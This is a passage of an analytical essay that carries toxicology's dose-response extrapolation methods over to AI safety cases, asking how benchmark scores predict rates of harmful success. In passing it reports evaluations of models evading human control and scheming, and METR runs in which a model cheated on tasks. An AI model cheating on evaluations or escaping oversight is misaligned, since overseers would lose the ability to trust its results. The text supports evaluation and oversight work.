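The probit and logistic models assume that each animal has its own tolerance. Other models start from the cell. The one-hit model assumes that a single event in a single cell can cause cancer and that the expected number of events is proportional to the dose, which makes the curve almost straight at low doses. The Weibull model replaces the dose with a power of the dose. In the multistage model, which Kitsos, Tavoularis and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Approaches for Modelling Cancer Bioassays*, review, a cell turns malignant only after passing through several stages, and the chemical can speed up each one:

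p = 1 − exp(−(θ₀ + θ₁·d + θ₂·d² + … + θₖ·dᵏ))

Here d is the dose and none of the θs is negative. As the dose falls, the higher powers of d shrink fastest, so the extra risk approaches θ₁·d unless θ₁ is exactly zero.

*Risks for human health related to the presence of pyrrolizidine alkaloids*, an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), lists the results for six groups of 50 female rats given riddelliine, a plant toxin. The daily doses were 0, 7, 24, 71, 236 and 714 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. No rat in the four lowest-dose groups developed the liver tumour in question, but 3 did at 236 micrograms and 38 did at 714. The one-hit model can't fit such a steep increase. If it matches the 76% rate at 714 micrograms, it predicts 38% at 236, where the actual rate was 6%.

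Each curve in the next table comes within a tenth of a percentage point of the rates in the top two groups. The doses are in micrograms per kilogram per day.

| Curve | Dose for 10% extra risk | Dose for one-in-a-million extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probit in log dose | 270 | 49 |
| Logistic in log dose | 276 | 10 |
| Weibull | 285 | 4.8 |
| Logistic in plain dose | 315 | 0.013 |
| Multistage (θ₁ = 0.0002, plus a fourth-power term) | 307 | 0.005 |

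The doses for a 10% risk are within 17% of each other, but the "safe" doses differ by a factor of about 10,000. The results from the 200 rats in the lower-dose groups don't show which curve is right. The logistic curve in plain dose predicts 2.3 tumours among them, but zero would still occur about one time in ten. The multistage curve predicts one tumour, so zero would not be surprising. A multistage curve with only a cubic term fits nearly as well, and its safe dose is 6 micrograms, more than a thousand times the other multistage curve's.

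A committee of the US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about data on benzo[a]pyrene and chlordane. The data gave no basis for determining the curve's shape at low doses, and were even consistent with no added risk at the lowest dose tested.

The curve that best fits the available data can still give wrong predictions at lower doses. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* tested this on insect larvae infected with bacteria. The researchers fitted two standard curves to the doses that infected more than 20% of the larvae, chose the better one by the Akaike criterion, and compared its predictions with the results at lower doses. They attribute the prediction errors to the bacteria helping one another, which both curves assume doesn't happen.

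### What very large experiments settled

The US National Center for Toxicological Research designed the ED01 study to measure the dose that adds one percentage point to the tumour rate. Ordinary studies at the time could detect increases of about 4–6 points. The researchers gave 24,192 female mice feed containing up to 150 parts per million of 2-acetylaminofluorene, a known carcinogen.

The study measured small effects far more precisely than earlier studies had, but scientists still disagreed about the shape of the curve. The liver tumour rate fell almost in a straight line as the dose decreased, while the bladder tumour rate dropped off sharply. The Center concluded that neither result contradicted the idea that every dose carries some risk. A Society of Toxicology task force reanalysed the data in 1981, accounting for when tumours appeared, and concluded that doses below 60 parts per million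 caused no bladder tumours. The Center's scientists rejected this, but after re-examining the tissue slides they conceded that the shape of the bladder curve at low doses "remains uncertain".

*Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012) describes a 1995 reanalysis that explains part of the argument. The bladder data seem to show a clear threshold when only the dose axis is logarithmic, but show little sign of one when both axes are. According to the reanalysis, detecting the bladder effect at the lowest dose would have taken 27,000 mice in that group alone, more than the whole study used.

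A study of nearly 5,000 rats given two nitrosamines was no more conclusive. Below 1 part per million, the rate of liver tumours was roughly proportional to the dose, at about 25% for 1 part per million and 2.5% for 0.1. But the researchers had to pool both sexes and both chemicals to see this pattern, and the rate of oesophageal tumours was not proportional to the dose.

A later study used 40,800 rainbow trout, which are cheaper to keep and rarely get cancer spontaneously. The researchers fed them dibenzo[a,l]pyrene and tried nine models, three of which fitted well. The table shows the dose, in parts per billion of feed, at which each of these three predicts a one-in-a-million risk. It also shows the dose estimated by drawing a straight line to zero from the dose that caused about 10% extra cancers.

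| Method | Liver cancer | Stomach cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzin–Rai model | 66 | 460 |
| Logistic-type model | 158 | 120 |
| Probit | 186 | 1,813 |
| Straight line to zero | 0.126 | 0.326 |

The fitted models' safe doses are within a factor of three of one another for liver cancer but differ fifteenfold for stomach cancer, where the low-dose results were less precise. The straight line gives safe doses 370 to 5,600 times lower than the fitted models. Here the low-dose results contradicted the line, but an ordinary study would have had no low-dose results to check it against.

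*Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food* reports that aflatoxin B1 did produce a straight-line response at low doses in trout experiments by the same research group. The curve's shape evidently depends on the chemical and the organ, so even a very large study of one chemical can't establish the curve's shape for another.

### The point of departure and the straight line

Regulators now rely on fitted curves mainly where there are data. They estimate the benchmark dose, which is the dose at which the extra risk reaches a chosen level, often 10%. If f is the fitted curve, the extra risk at dose d is

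(f(d) − f(0))/(1 − f(0))

Extra risk is the chance that the chemical causes a tumour in an animal that wouldn't otherwise have had one. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) generally start extrapolating from the lower 95% confidence limit on the dose that produces a benchmark level of extra risk. This starting point is called the point of departure. An ordinary study with about 50 animals per group can support a benchmark between 1% and 10%. A point of departure far below the data would depend too much on the model, and one too far above the lowest doses would ignore what the data show about the curve's shape there.

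EPA draws a straight line from the point of departure to zero extra risk if the chemical damages DNA directly, or if nobody has established how it causes tumours. If the biology shows that the response isn't linear at low doses, EPA can use a biological model or set a reference dose instead. For riddelliine, a line from the Weibull curve's 10% dose gives a safe dose of 0.003 micrograms, which is lower than the safe dose from any curve in the first table. Starting the line from the lower confidence limit would reduce the safe dose further.

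The best argument for the line is that chemicals often add to processes already under way. Suppose that an animal's ordinary risk of cancer is the same as if it were already receiving a dose d₀ of the chemical. An additional small dose d then raises the risk by

P(d₀ + d) − P(d₀) ≈ P′(d₀)·d

which is proportional to d even if P is strongly curved. For example, suppose that risk grows as the cube of the total dose and that d₀ is 1. Adding 0.1 raises the risk by 33%, and adding 0.01 raises it by 3%. Without the background dose, the same tenfold cut would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) showed that this makes the response linear at low doses under almost any model. For multistage models, they found the line quite accurate as long as the extra risk is smaller than the spontaneous risk. This may explain the rat results, since untreated rats did get liver cancer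 but none got cancer of the oesophagus.

Critics say the line exaggerates many risks, as it did in the first trout study. Some chemicals also seem to have real thresholds. In mice, daily doses of ethyl methanesulfonate up to 80 milligrams per kilogram didn't cause the kind of chromosome damage being measured, although the closely related ethylnitrosourea showed no threshold. Defenders reply that individual thresholds don't imply a threshold for a population, because people differ in sensitivity and some are already close to their threshold. According to *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, most participants at a 2007 workshop accepted the line as the default for other diseases as well as cancer. Rhomberg (2009) objected in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate* that extending the line beyond cancer would overturn decades of practice on the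 basis of a cursory argument.

A straight line drawn to zero can also understate a risk. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, gave mice single large doses of a carcinogen, followed by a tumour-promoting substance. Cutting the carcinogen dose 30-fold reduced the effect only threefold, because even the lowest dose nearly saturated the response. A line from the higher doses to zero would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more.

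A dose-response curve that is correct for rats may not apply to people. OEHHA, California's environmental health agency, notes that the International Agency for Research on Cancer reclassified saccharin in 1999, after concluding that it causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that doesn't apply to humans. Another committee of the National Academies thought EPA's risk estimates could be off by five or six orders of magnitude from all sources of error combined.

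### Averaging the models

EFSA averages several models instead of choosing one. Minewaki, Ohigashi and Sozu (2024), in *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models in Bayesian benchmark dose*, explain the method, called Bayesian model averaging. If all the models start out equally credible, the weight on model k is

wₖ = P(data | model k) / (sum of P(data | model) over all the models)

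Each probability is an average over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand, so a model doesn't get a high weight just because one finely tuned version of it fits. The software uses these weights to combine the models' distributions for the benchmark dose, so the resulting interval includes the uncertainty from differences between the curves, which an interval from a single curve leaves out.

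The weights are hard to calculate exactly, and software packages approximate them in different ways. Minewaki and colleagues compared five approximations on four datasets and found that two common ones could be very inaccurate. Bridge sampling, which EFSA's software offers, was the most accurate. A better calculation doesn't help if the candidate models are poor, and Idahosa-Taylor warns that many of them may be inadequate.

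Averaging also can't make up for missing data at low doses, because the weights depend on how well the models fit the doses tested. Suppose the plain-dose logistic had a weight of 10% in the riddelliine example and the Weibull had 90%. The average risk would reach one in a million at 0.13 micrograms, almost entirely because of the logistic. Doubling the logistic's weight to 20% would halve that dose.

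European regulators avoid this by using the average only for the benchmark dose. They then divide its lower limit by the dose people actually receive, and regard a result above 10,000 as a low concern. This ratio, called the margin of exposure, is not an estimate of risk, and anyone who wants to know what it means for health still has to choose a curve. For example, if the benchmark dose carries a 10% risk, a straight line gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 at a margin of 10,000, while a steeper curve could give a far lower risk.

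### What carries over to AI

The benchmark dose carries over fairly well, because the candidate curves nearly agree within or near the observed range. The straight line beyond it is another matter, because its safety depends on the direction of extrapolation. If a curve f starts at zero and bends upward, then

f(t·d) ≤ t·f(d) when t is between 0 and 1, and f(t·d) ≥ t·f(d) when t is above 1

The straight line is t·f(d). If the risk grows as the square of the dose and is 10% at a dose of 1, the line gives 5% at half the dose, where the true risk is 2.5%. Toxicologists extend the line down to lower doses, so it overestimates the risk and errs towards caution. A line extended upward from weak models underestimates the risk, as in the earlier example, where it predicted 30% and the logistic curve predicted 52%.

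When the anchor studies cover strong models and the new model is weak, the toxicologists' line, which runs from the weaker study to the origin, gives a higher and therefore safer estimate than the line most modellers would draw. In the earlier example, with rates of 40% at a score of 0.60 and 60% at 0.80, the line through both studies gave 5% for a model scoring 0.25. The toxicologists' line gives 17%, slightly above the logistic curve's 14%. Their line needs a correction for people who succeed without AI, just as EPA corrects for background tumours. It also underestimates the rate if the true curve flattens as scores rise, which could happen when the benchmark is harder than the real task.

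A score of zero is a less reliable anchor for a curve than a dose of zero. A dose of zero means that the animal received none of the chemical, and researchers can measure the tumour rate there directly. Models of very different ability can all score zero on a benchmark. Scores also have no unit comparable to the number of molecules in a dose, so doubling a score has no fixed meaning. Finally, toxicologists can assign animals to doses at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Two models with different scores may also differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

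The argument from background processes may partly apply to AI. If a weak model gives people slightly more of the help they already get from the internet, their success rate might rise roughly in proportion to that help. Crump and colleagues' result covers small additions to an existing process, so it would give no reason to expect the same proportion from a model that can do most of the task itself.

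## What can be concluded when the right curve is unknown

A developer that can't use the toxicologists' straight line still has to decide what to do with a new model. It could refuse to extrapolate, require several curves to agree, average them, commit to a cautious curve beforehand, or argue for one curve based on how the harm comes about. The invented example with a 40% decision threshold is useful for comparing these options. Its anchor studies found success rates of 5% at a benchmark score of 0.30 and 15% at 0.50, and the new model scores 0.80.

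### Claiming nothing beyond the studies

The weakest useful assumption is that the outcome rate never falls as the score rises. Under this assumption, any model that scores 0.50 or less has a rate no higher than the 15% measured at 0.50, so the developer can show that it is below the threshold without choosing a curve. Sampling error hardly affects this conclusion. If the study at 0.50 had 60 successes in 400 attempts, the upper end of its 95% interval is about 19%.

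Above 0.50 the assumption gives only a lower limit. The new model's rate is at least 15% and could be 100%, so the developer can't claim that it is under 40%. If the decision threshold were 10%, the same lower limit would be enough to reject the inability claim, again without a curve.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, already uses this reasoning. Its safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, exempt a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model from some duties, such as evaluation by outsiders. To qualify, the model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, including tests of general ability and of the specific risk, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. *The EU Code of Practice*,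 a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it doesn't have to repeat the work for them.

The rule is only as reliable as its reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without going through the Code's full risk assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risk is unacceptable. Such a model may have no anchor study. If it later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or to meet the full requirements for the models that relied on it.

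Developers who rely on order alone also can't clear a model that is stronger than every model with an anchor study. Frontier developers mostly release such models, so they will want a more permissive method.

### Requiring every plausible curve to agree

The developer could accept an inability claim only if every plausible curve supports it. The six curves compared earlier all stay below the 40% threshold up to a score of about 0.68, where the exponential crosses it. At 0.55 their predictions range from 17.5% to 19.7%, so a model with that score passes whichever of the six is right. At 0.80 only the line and the sigmoid with a 30% ceiling are below 40%, so the new model does not pass.

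The limit of 0.68 depends on which curves are on the list. Each row of the next table adds to the curves in the rows above it.

| Curves on the list | Score up to which all of them stay below 40% |
|---|---|
| Linear, and the sigmoid with a 30% ceiling | 1.00 |
| Probit | 0.76 |
| Logistic | 0.72 |
| Complementary log-log and exponential | 0.68 |
| Logistic with a floor of 4% | 0.62 |
| Cauchy | 0.58 |
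| Any curve that never falls | 0.50 |

Adding curves to the list can lower the limit but never raise it. If the list includes every curve that never falls, the developer is again assuming only that a higher score never means a lower rate of harmful success. The developer can't use the anchor studies to decide when to stop adding curves, because all these curves pass through both points. A third study could in principle rule out the Cauchy curve, but distinguishing it from the logistic curve at a score of 0.40 would take about 3,900 attempts.

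Ge and colleagues acknowledge this kind of judgement in their work on time horizons. They write that they could have considered a wide range of functional forms, and they adopt the sigmoid, the exponential and the spline as "plausible candidates". The judgement is more delicate in a safety case because a developer that wants to release a model benefits from a short list. Someone without that interest should draw up the list, preferably before anyone knows the new model's score. The list should include a curve with a floor above zero whenever some people could succeed without AI.

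### Averaging the curves

Averaging the curves' predictions prevents one extreme curve from determining the decision by itself, but the result depends on which curves are included. With equal weights, the six curves' average prediction for the new model is 49%, so the developer would stop it. If the modeller had left out the exponential and the complementary log-log, the average of the remaining four would be 39% and the model would pass.

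More data would do little to correct a poor choice of weights. Suppose a third study at a score of 0.40 found 35 successes in 400 attempts, almost exactly what the logistic curve predicts. Even if the first two studies had measured their rates perfectly, that result would be only 1.4 times as likely under the logistic curve as under the line. A modeller who began with equal weights on those two curves would raise the weight on the logistic curve only from 50% to 59%.

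The weights can also depend on technical choices that weren't meant as judgements about the curve. Minewaki and colleagues fitted eight curves to an experiment with 90 animals, giving each curve the same weight beforehand. Their most accurate calculation put 24% of the final weight on the logistic curve and 7% on the probit. A common approximation that ignores the prior on each curve's parameters gave 26% and 27%. Part of the gap between 24% and 7% probably comes from the scale of the parameters. When the two curves fit the same data, the logistic's intercept and slope are each about 1.7 times the probit's. If both curves have the same flat prior range for these parameters, the values that fit well occupy nearly three times as much of that range for the logistic, which raises its weight.

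An average below the 40% threshold is a weak guarantee. With equal weights on the six curves, the average stays under 40% up to a score of about 0.74. At that score the logistic, complementary log-log and exponential curves give rates between 43% and 56%, so a model would pass even though half the curves put its rate above the threshold. A rule better suited to a safety claim would limit the total weight on curves that give a rate of 40% or more. For the new model that weight is two thirds, although this figure depends on the prior as much as the average does.

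### Committing to a cautious curve in advance

A developer could avoid weighting the curves by choosing one pessimistic curve before testing the model and keeping to it. The exponential is a reasonable candidate because it gives the highest prediction of the six for the new model. It is also cautious in the earlier example where the anchor studies covered strong models, putting the small model's outcome rate at 20%, compared with 14% for the logistic. Its rate passes 100% at a score of 0.85, so it can't be right everywhere, but it only has to be an upper limit up to the threshold.

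The drawback of this rule is false alarms, because the developer stops every model that scores 0.68 or more. If the logistic curve is right, the unnecessary stops fall between scores of 0.68 and 0.72, where true rates run from 34% to 40%. If the linear curve is right, they run from 0.68, where the true rate is 24%, up to a perfect score. If real success levels off at 30%, every stop is a false alarm. Using the Cauchy curve would be more cautious still, but the developer would then stop a model scoring 0.60, whose true rate is only 24% if the logistic curve is right.

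How much a false alarm matters depends on what "stopping" a model involves. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, as having High capability in biology and released it with the matching safeguards, according to its system card. Under a policy like that, a false alarm means some extra engineering and some refused requests for legitimate users. If the only response to an alarm were to cancel the release, a developer would be under much more pressure to replace the cautious curve with one that allowed the release.

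METR was similarly cautious in its own evaluation of the model, in which it assessed whether OpenAI's models could, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive and spread outside human control. It resampled its data many times, calculated a current time horizon and a growth rate from each sample, and projected the horizon forward. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had an equally capable model internally for some time. The model's measured 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the worst-case projection, taken at the 97.5th percentile, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most similar methods would give an upper bound below 20 hours, a level it considered too low for either danger.

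That worst case covered sampling error and uncertainty about past growth, but not a break in the trend, which METR said it couldn't rule out. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was out with an ordinary estimate of about 12 hours for its horizon, which nearly reached the worst case about two months early. This doesn't contradict the projection, which was for OpenAI rather than the company that made Claude. But a curve or bound that looks pessimistic when the developer chooses it may not be pessimistic enough.

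### Justifying one curve by its mechanism

Knowing how a harmful task succeeds or fails could justify choosing one curve over another. Suppose the task consists of several equally hard, independent steps, and each step's success rate follows a logistic curve in the score. Whatever the number of steps, such a curve can be fitted exactly to both anchor studies. The fitted curve predicts a rate of 52% for the new model if there is one step, 45% if there are two, and 41% if there are five. The prediction is above the threshold with eight steps (40.1%) and below it with nine (39.9%), and it approaches 38% as the number of steps grows. Even a developer who understands the mechanism correctly may therefore be unable to tell whether the new model's rate is above the threshold without also knowing details such as the number of steps.

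The account still helps, because researchers can measure the steps. With five steps, the anchor studies' overall rates of 5% and 15% correspond to 55% and 68% per step. These rates are in the middle of the curve, where the choice of link function matters less. When the step rates are extrapolated instead of the overall rate, the logistic, probit, complementary log-log and linear curves give overall rates of 41%, 43%, 49% and 55% for the new model. These predictions span 14 points, compared with 30 when the overall rate is extrapolated, and all four now imply that the model should be stopped.

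To rely on this account, a developer would need to show that it had identified all the steps, measure the success rate at each one separately, and check that multiplying those rates gives the overall rate. The Active Site trial's three core tasks would have failed that last check. The account should also predict data not used in the fit, such as the step rates for a third AI model. Arguing for the complementary log-log curve would instead require data showing that an attacker's repeated tries fail independently, and arguing for the probit would require a measure of how difficulty varies between real attempts.

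Strong evidence is necessary because one doubtful step limits confidence in the whole safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a small part of the hacking inability argument. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each. If the choice of curve is one of the components, a developer that is 80% sure of the mechanism behind its curve can't be more than 80% sure of the conclusion.

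Barrett and colleagues suggest that giving several different arguments for the same claim, or including a probability in the claim, might ease this problem. When fitting a curve, the developer could claim only that the rate of harmful success is below 40% under every curve on a stated list. The developer could be almost certain of that, but a decision-maker would still have to judge whether the list was long enough.

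### If benchmark scores only rank models

All of these methods, except the one that uses only the order of scores, depend on the distance between scores, and some critics deny that this distance means anything. A student who answers six questions out of ten is probably better at maths than one who answers four, but isn't 50% better. Similarly, an increase from 0.30 to 0.50 on a benchmark needn't represent the same gain in ability as an increase from 0.60 to 0.80. Converting scores into a capability number doesn't solve the problem, because the curve the modeller assumes in the conversion determines the spacing of those numbers.

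If scores only rank the models, any rescaling that preserves the ranking is equally valid. A rescaling could leave 0.30 and 0.50 unchanged and move the new model's score of 0.80 to any point above 0.50. A logistic curve on the new scale could then give the new model any rate between 15% and 100%, so the ranking implies only that the rate is somewhere in that range.

This objection is strong against extrapolating a fitted curve, but not against every use of one. A modeller with anchor studies at twenty different scores could estimate the rates between them by joining the points, whatever the units meant. The spacing of the score scale becomes crucial beyond the last study, because there the modeller assumes that a straight line continues.

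Defenders of capability scales reply that a conclusion holds if every reasonable curve leads to it. The example supports this near the scores that were studied. At a score of 0.55, a logistic curve in the logarithm of the score gives 18% and one in the log-odds of the score gives 19%, both within the range of the six raw-score curves. At 0.80 the same two curves give different verdicts, so the reply doesn't settle the verdict for the new model. Switching curves is still a useful check, and Ho and colleagues did this by refitting their capability index with a clipped line. But they used the same shape for every benchmark, so their check would not detect errors caused by different benchmarks needing differently shaped curves.

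The argument also depends partly on the word "reasonable", since an extreme rescaling could put 0.55 arbitrarily far from 0.50. A developer could support the claim that the gap is small by testing the model on several unrelated benchmarks. If it is only slightly ahead of the studied model on all of them, a large hidden jump in ability is less likely, unless all the scores are near a floor or ceiling.

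### The case for a logistic default

An evaluator might therefore propose, as a convention, that everyone use a logistic curve in the raw score unless they can justify something else. This curve has two parameters, about as many as two or three anchor studies can support, and its predictions stay between 0 and 1. Outsiders can easily reproduce it. A convention also prevents a developer from choosing the linear curve just because its prediction is more favorable once a model has scored 0.80.

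Some empirical evidence also supports the logistic curve. When METR compared curves on its software tasks, a logistic curve with a shared slope best predicted the held-out results. In the invented example, the logistic curve is also near the middle of the six curves, and its prediction of 52% for the new model is close to the average of the six predictions.

However, an inability claim needs a limit that is unlikely to be too lenient, and a curve in the middle will be too lenient fairly often. A model that scores just under the logistic curve's threshold of 0.72 would pass, but its true rate would be about 50% if the exponential curve were right, or 68% if 4% of people succeed without AI and a logistic curve with that floor were right. METR's comparison used harmless tasks that mostly fall in the middle of the curve, so it provides little evidence about either possibility.

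A logistic default also leaves the developer free to choose the benchmark and, unless the convention fixes it, the scale of the score. A logistic curve is most useful as a common reference in every safety case, so that readers can compare the cases. The curve alone doesn't justify clearing a model whose score is well outside the observed range.

### What a safety case should report

Existing standards cover part of what a reader needs to judge an extrapolated claim. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under this standard, developers should state which results would count for or against a dangerous capability, what evidence would falsify their conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions before testing. They should also predict near-term performance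 and describe any notable disagreements about the results. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body and publishing that body's statement.

The EU Code has similar requirements for developers' reports to regulators. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute site, developers must justify their conclusion that a model's risk is acceptable, describe their safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The margins must allow for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This provision is useful for fitted curves because many forecasts of AI capability have been too low. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and explain the assumptions behind the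 estimate.

Neither the Code nor the STREAM checklist specifically covers which curve connects a score to a rate of harm, or what would happen under a different one. Published evaluations partly address this in other ways. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind was unusually explicit about doubts that could defeat its argument, and it released its evaluations so that others could run them. In its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI reported that the model was below the High threshold for hacking but that it expected later models to cross the threshold soon.

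METR's report on the same model has a section on how its conclusion could be wrong. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate of the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating runs as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither change affected the conclusion. METR varied the data but kept the logistic curve. A safety case that extrapolates should similarly check whether its conclusion holds under other curves.

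In such a case, the developer should report every curve it tried, including those that gave unwelcome answers, and the score scale each one used. It should also report the distance from the new model's score to the nearest anchor study, and the threshold score under each curve. The next table does this for the new model and for a weaker one scoring 0.55.

| | Model scoring 0.55 | Model scoring 0.80 |
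|---|---|---|
| Distance above the nearest anchor study | 0.05, a quarter of the observed range | 0.30, one and a half times the observed range |
| Predicted rates under the six curves | 17.5–19.7% | 27.5–77.9% |
| Prediction under the Cauchy curve | 27% | 93% |
| Curves among the six that clear the model | all six | linear, and the sigmoid with a 30% ceiling |
| Lowest threshold score among the six | 0.68 | 0.68 |

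Barrett and colleagues recommend using visuals to convey the level of confidence to executives. A chart of these curves spreading apart above a score of 0.50 would make the difference between the two models clear even to executives who don't know what a link function is. Barrett and colleagues also want people outside the company to look for flaws in the argument. Here, those reviewers could start by proposing curves the developer left out.

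Finally, the developer should state what result would refute its inability claim. For the model scoring 0.55, a success rate of 40% or more in an anchor study would do so. A rate of 30% in a study with 400 attempts would not refute the claim, but it would contradict all six curves, and the developer would have to withdraw the limit of 0.68 it had planned to use for later models. The developer has no inability claim for the model scoring 0.80, and the direct remedy is an anchor study at a score closer to the threshold.
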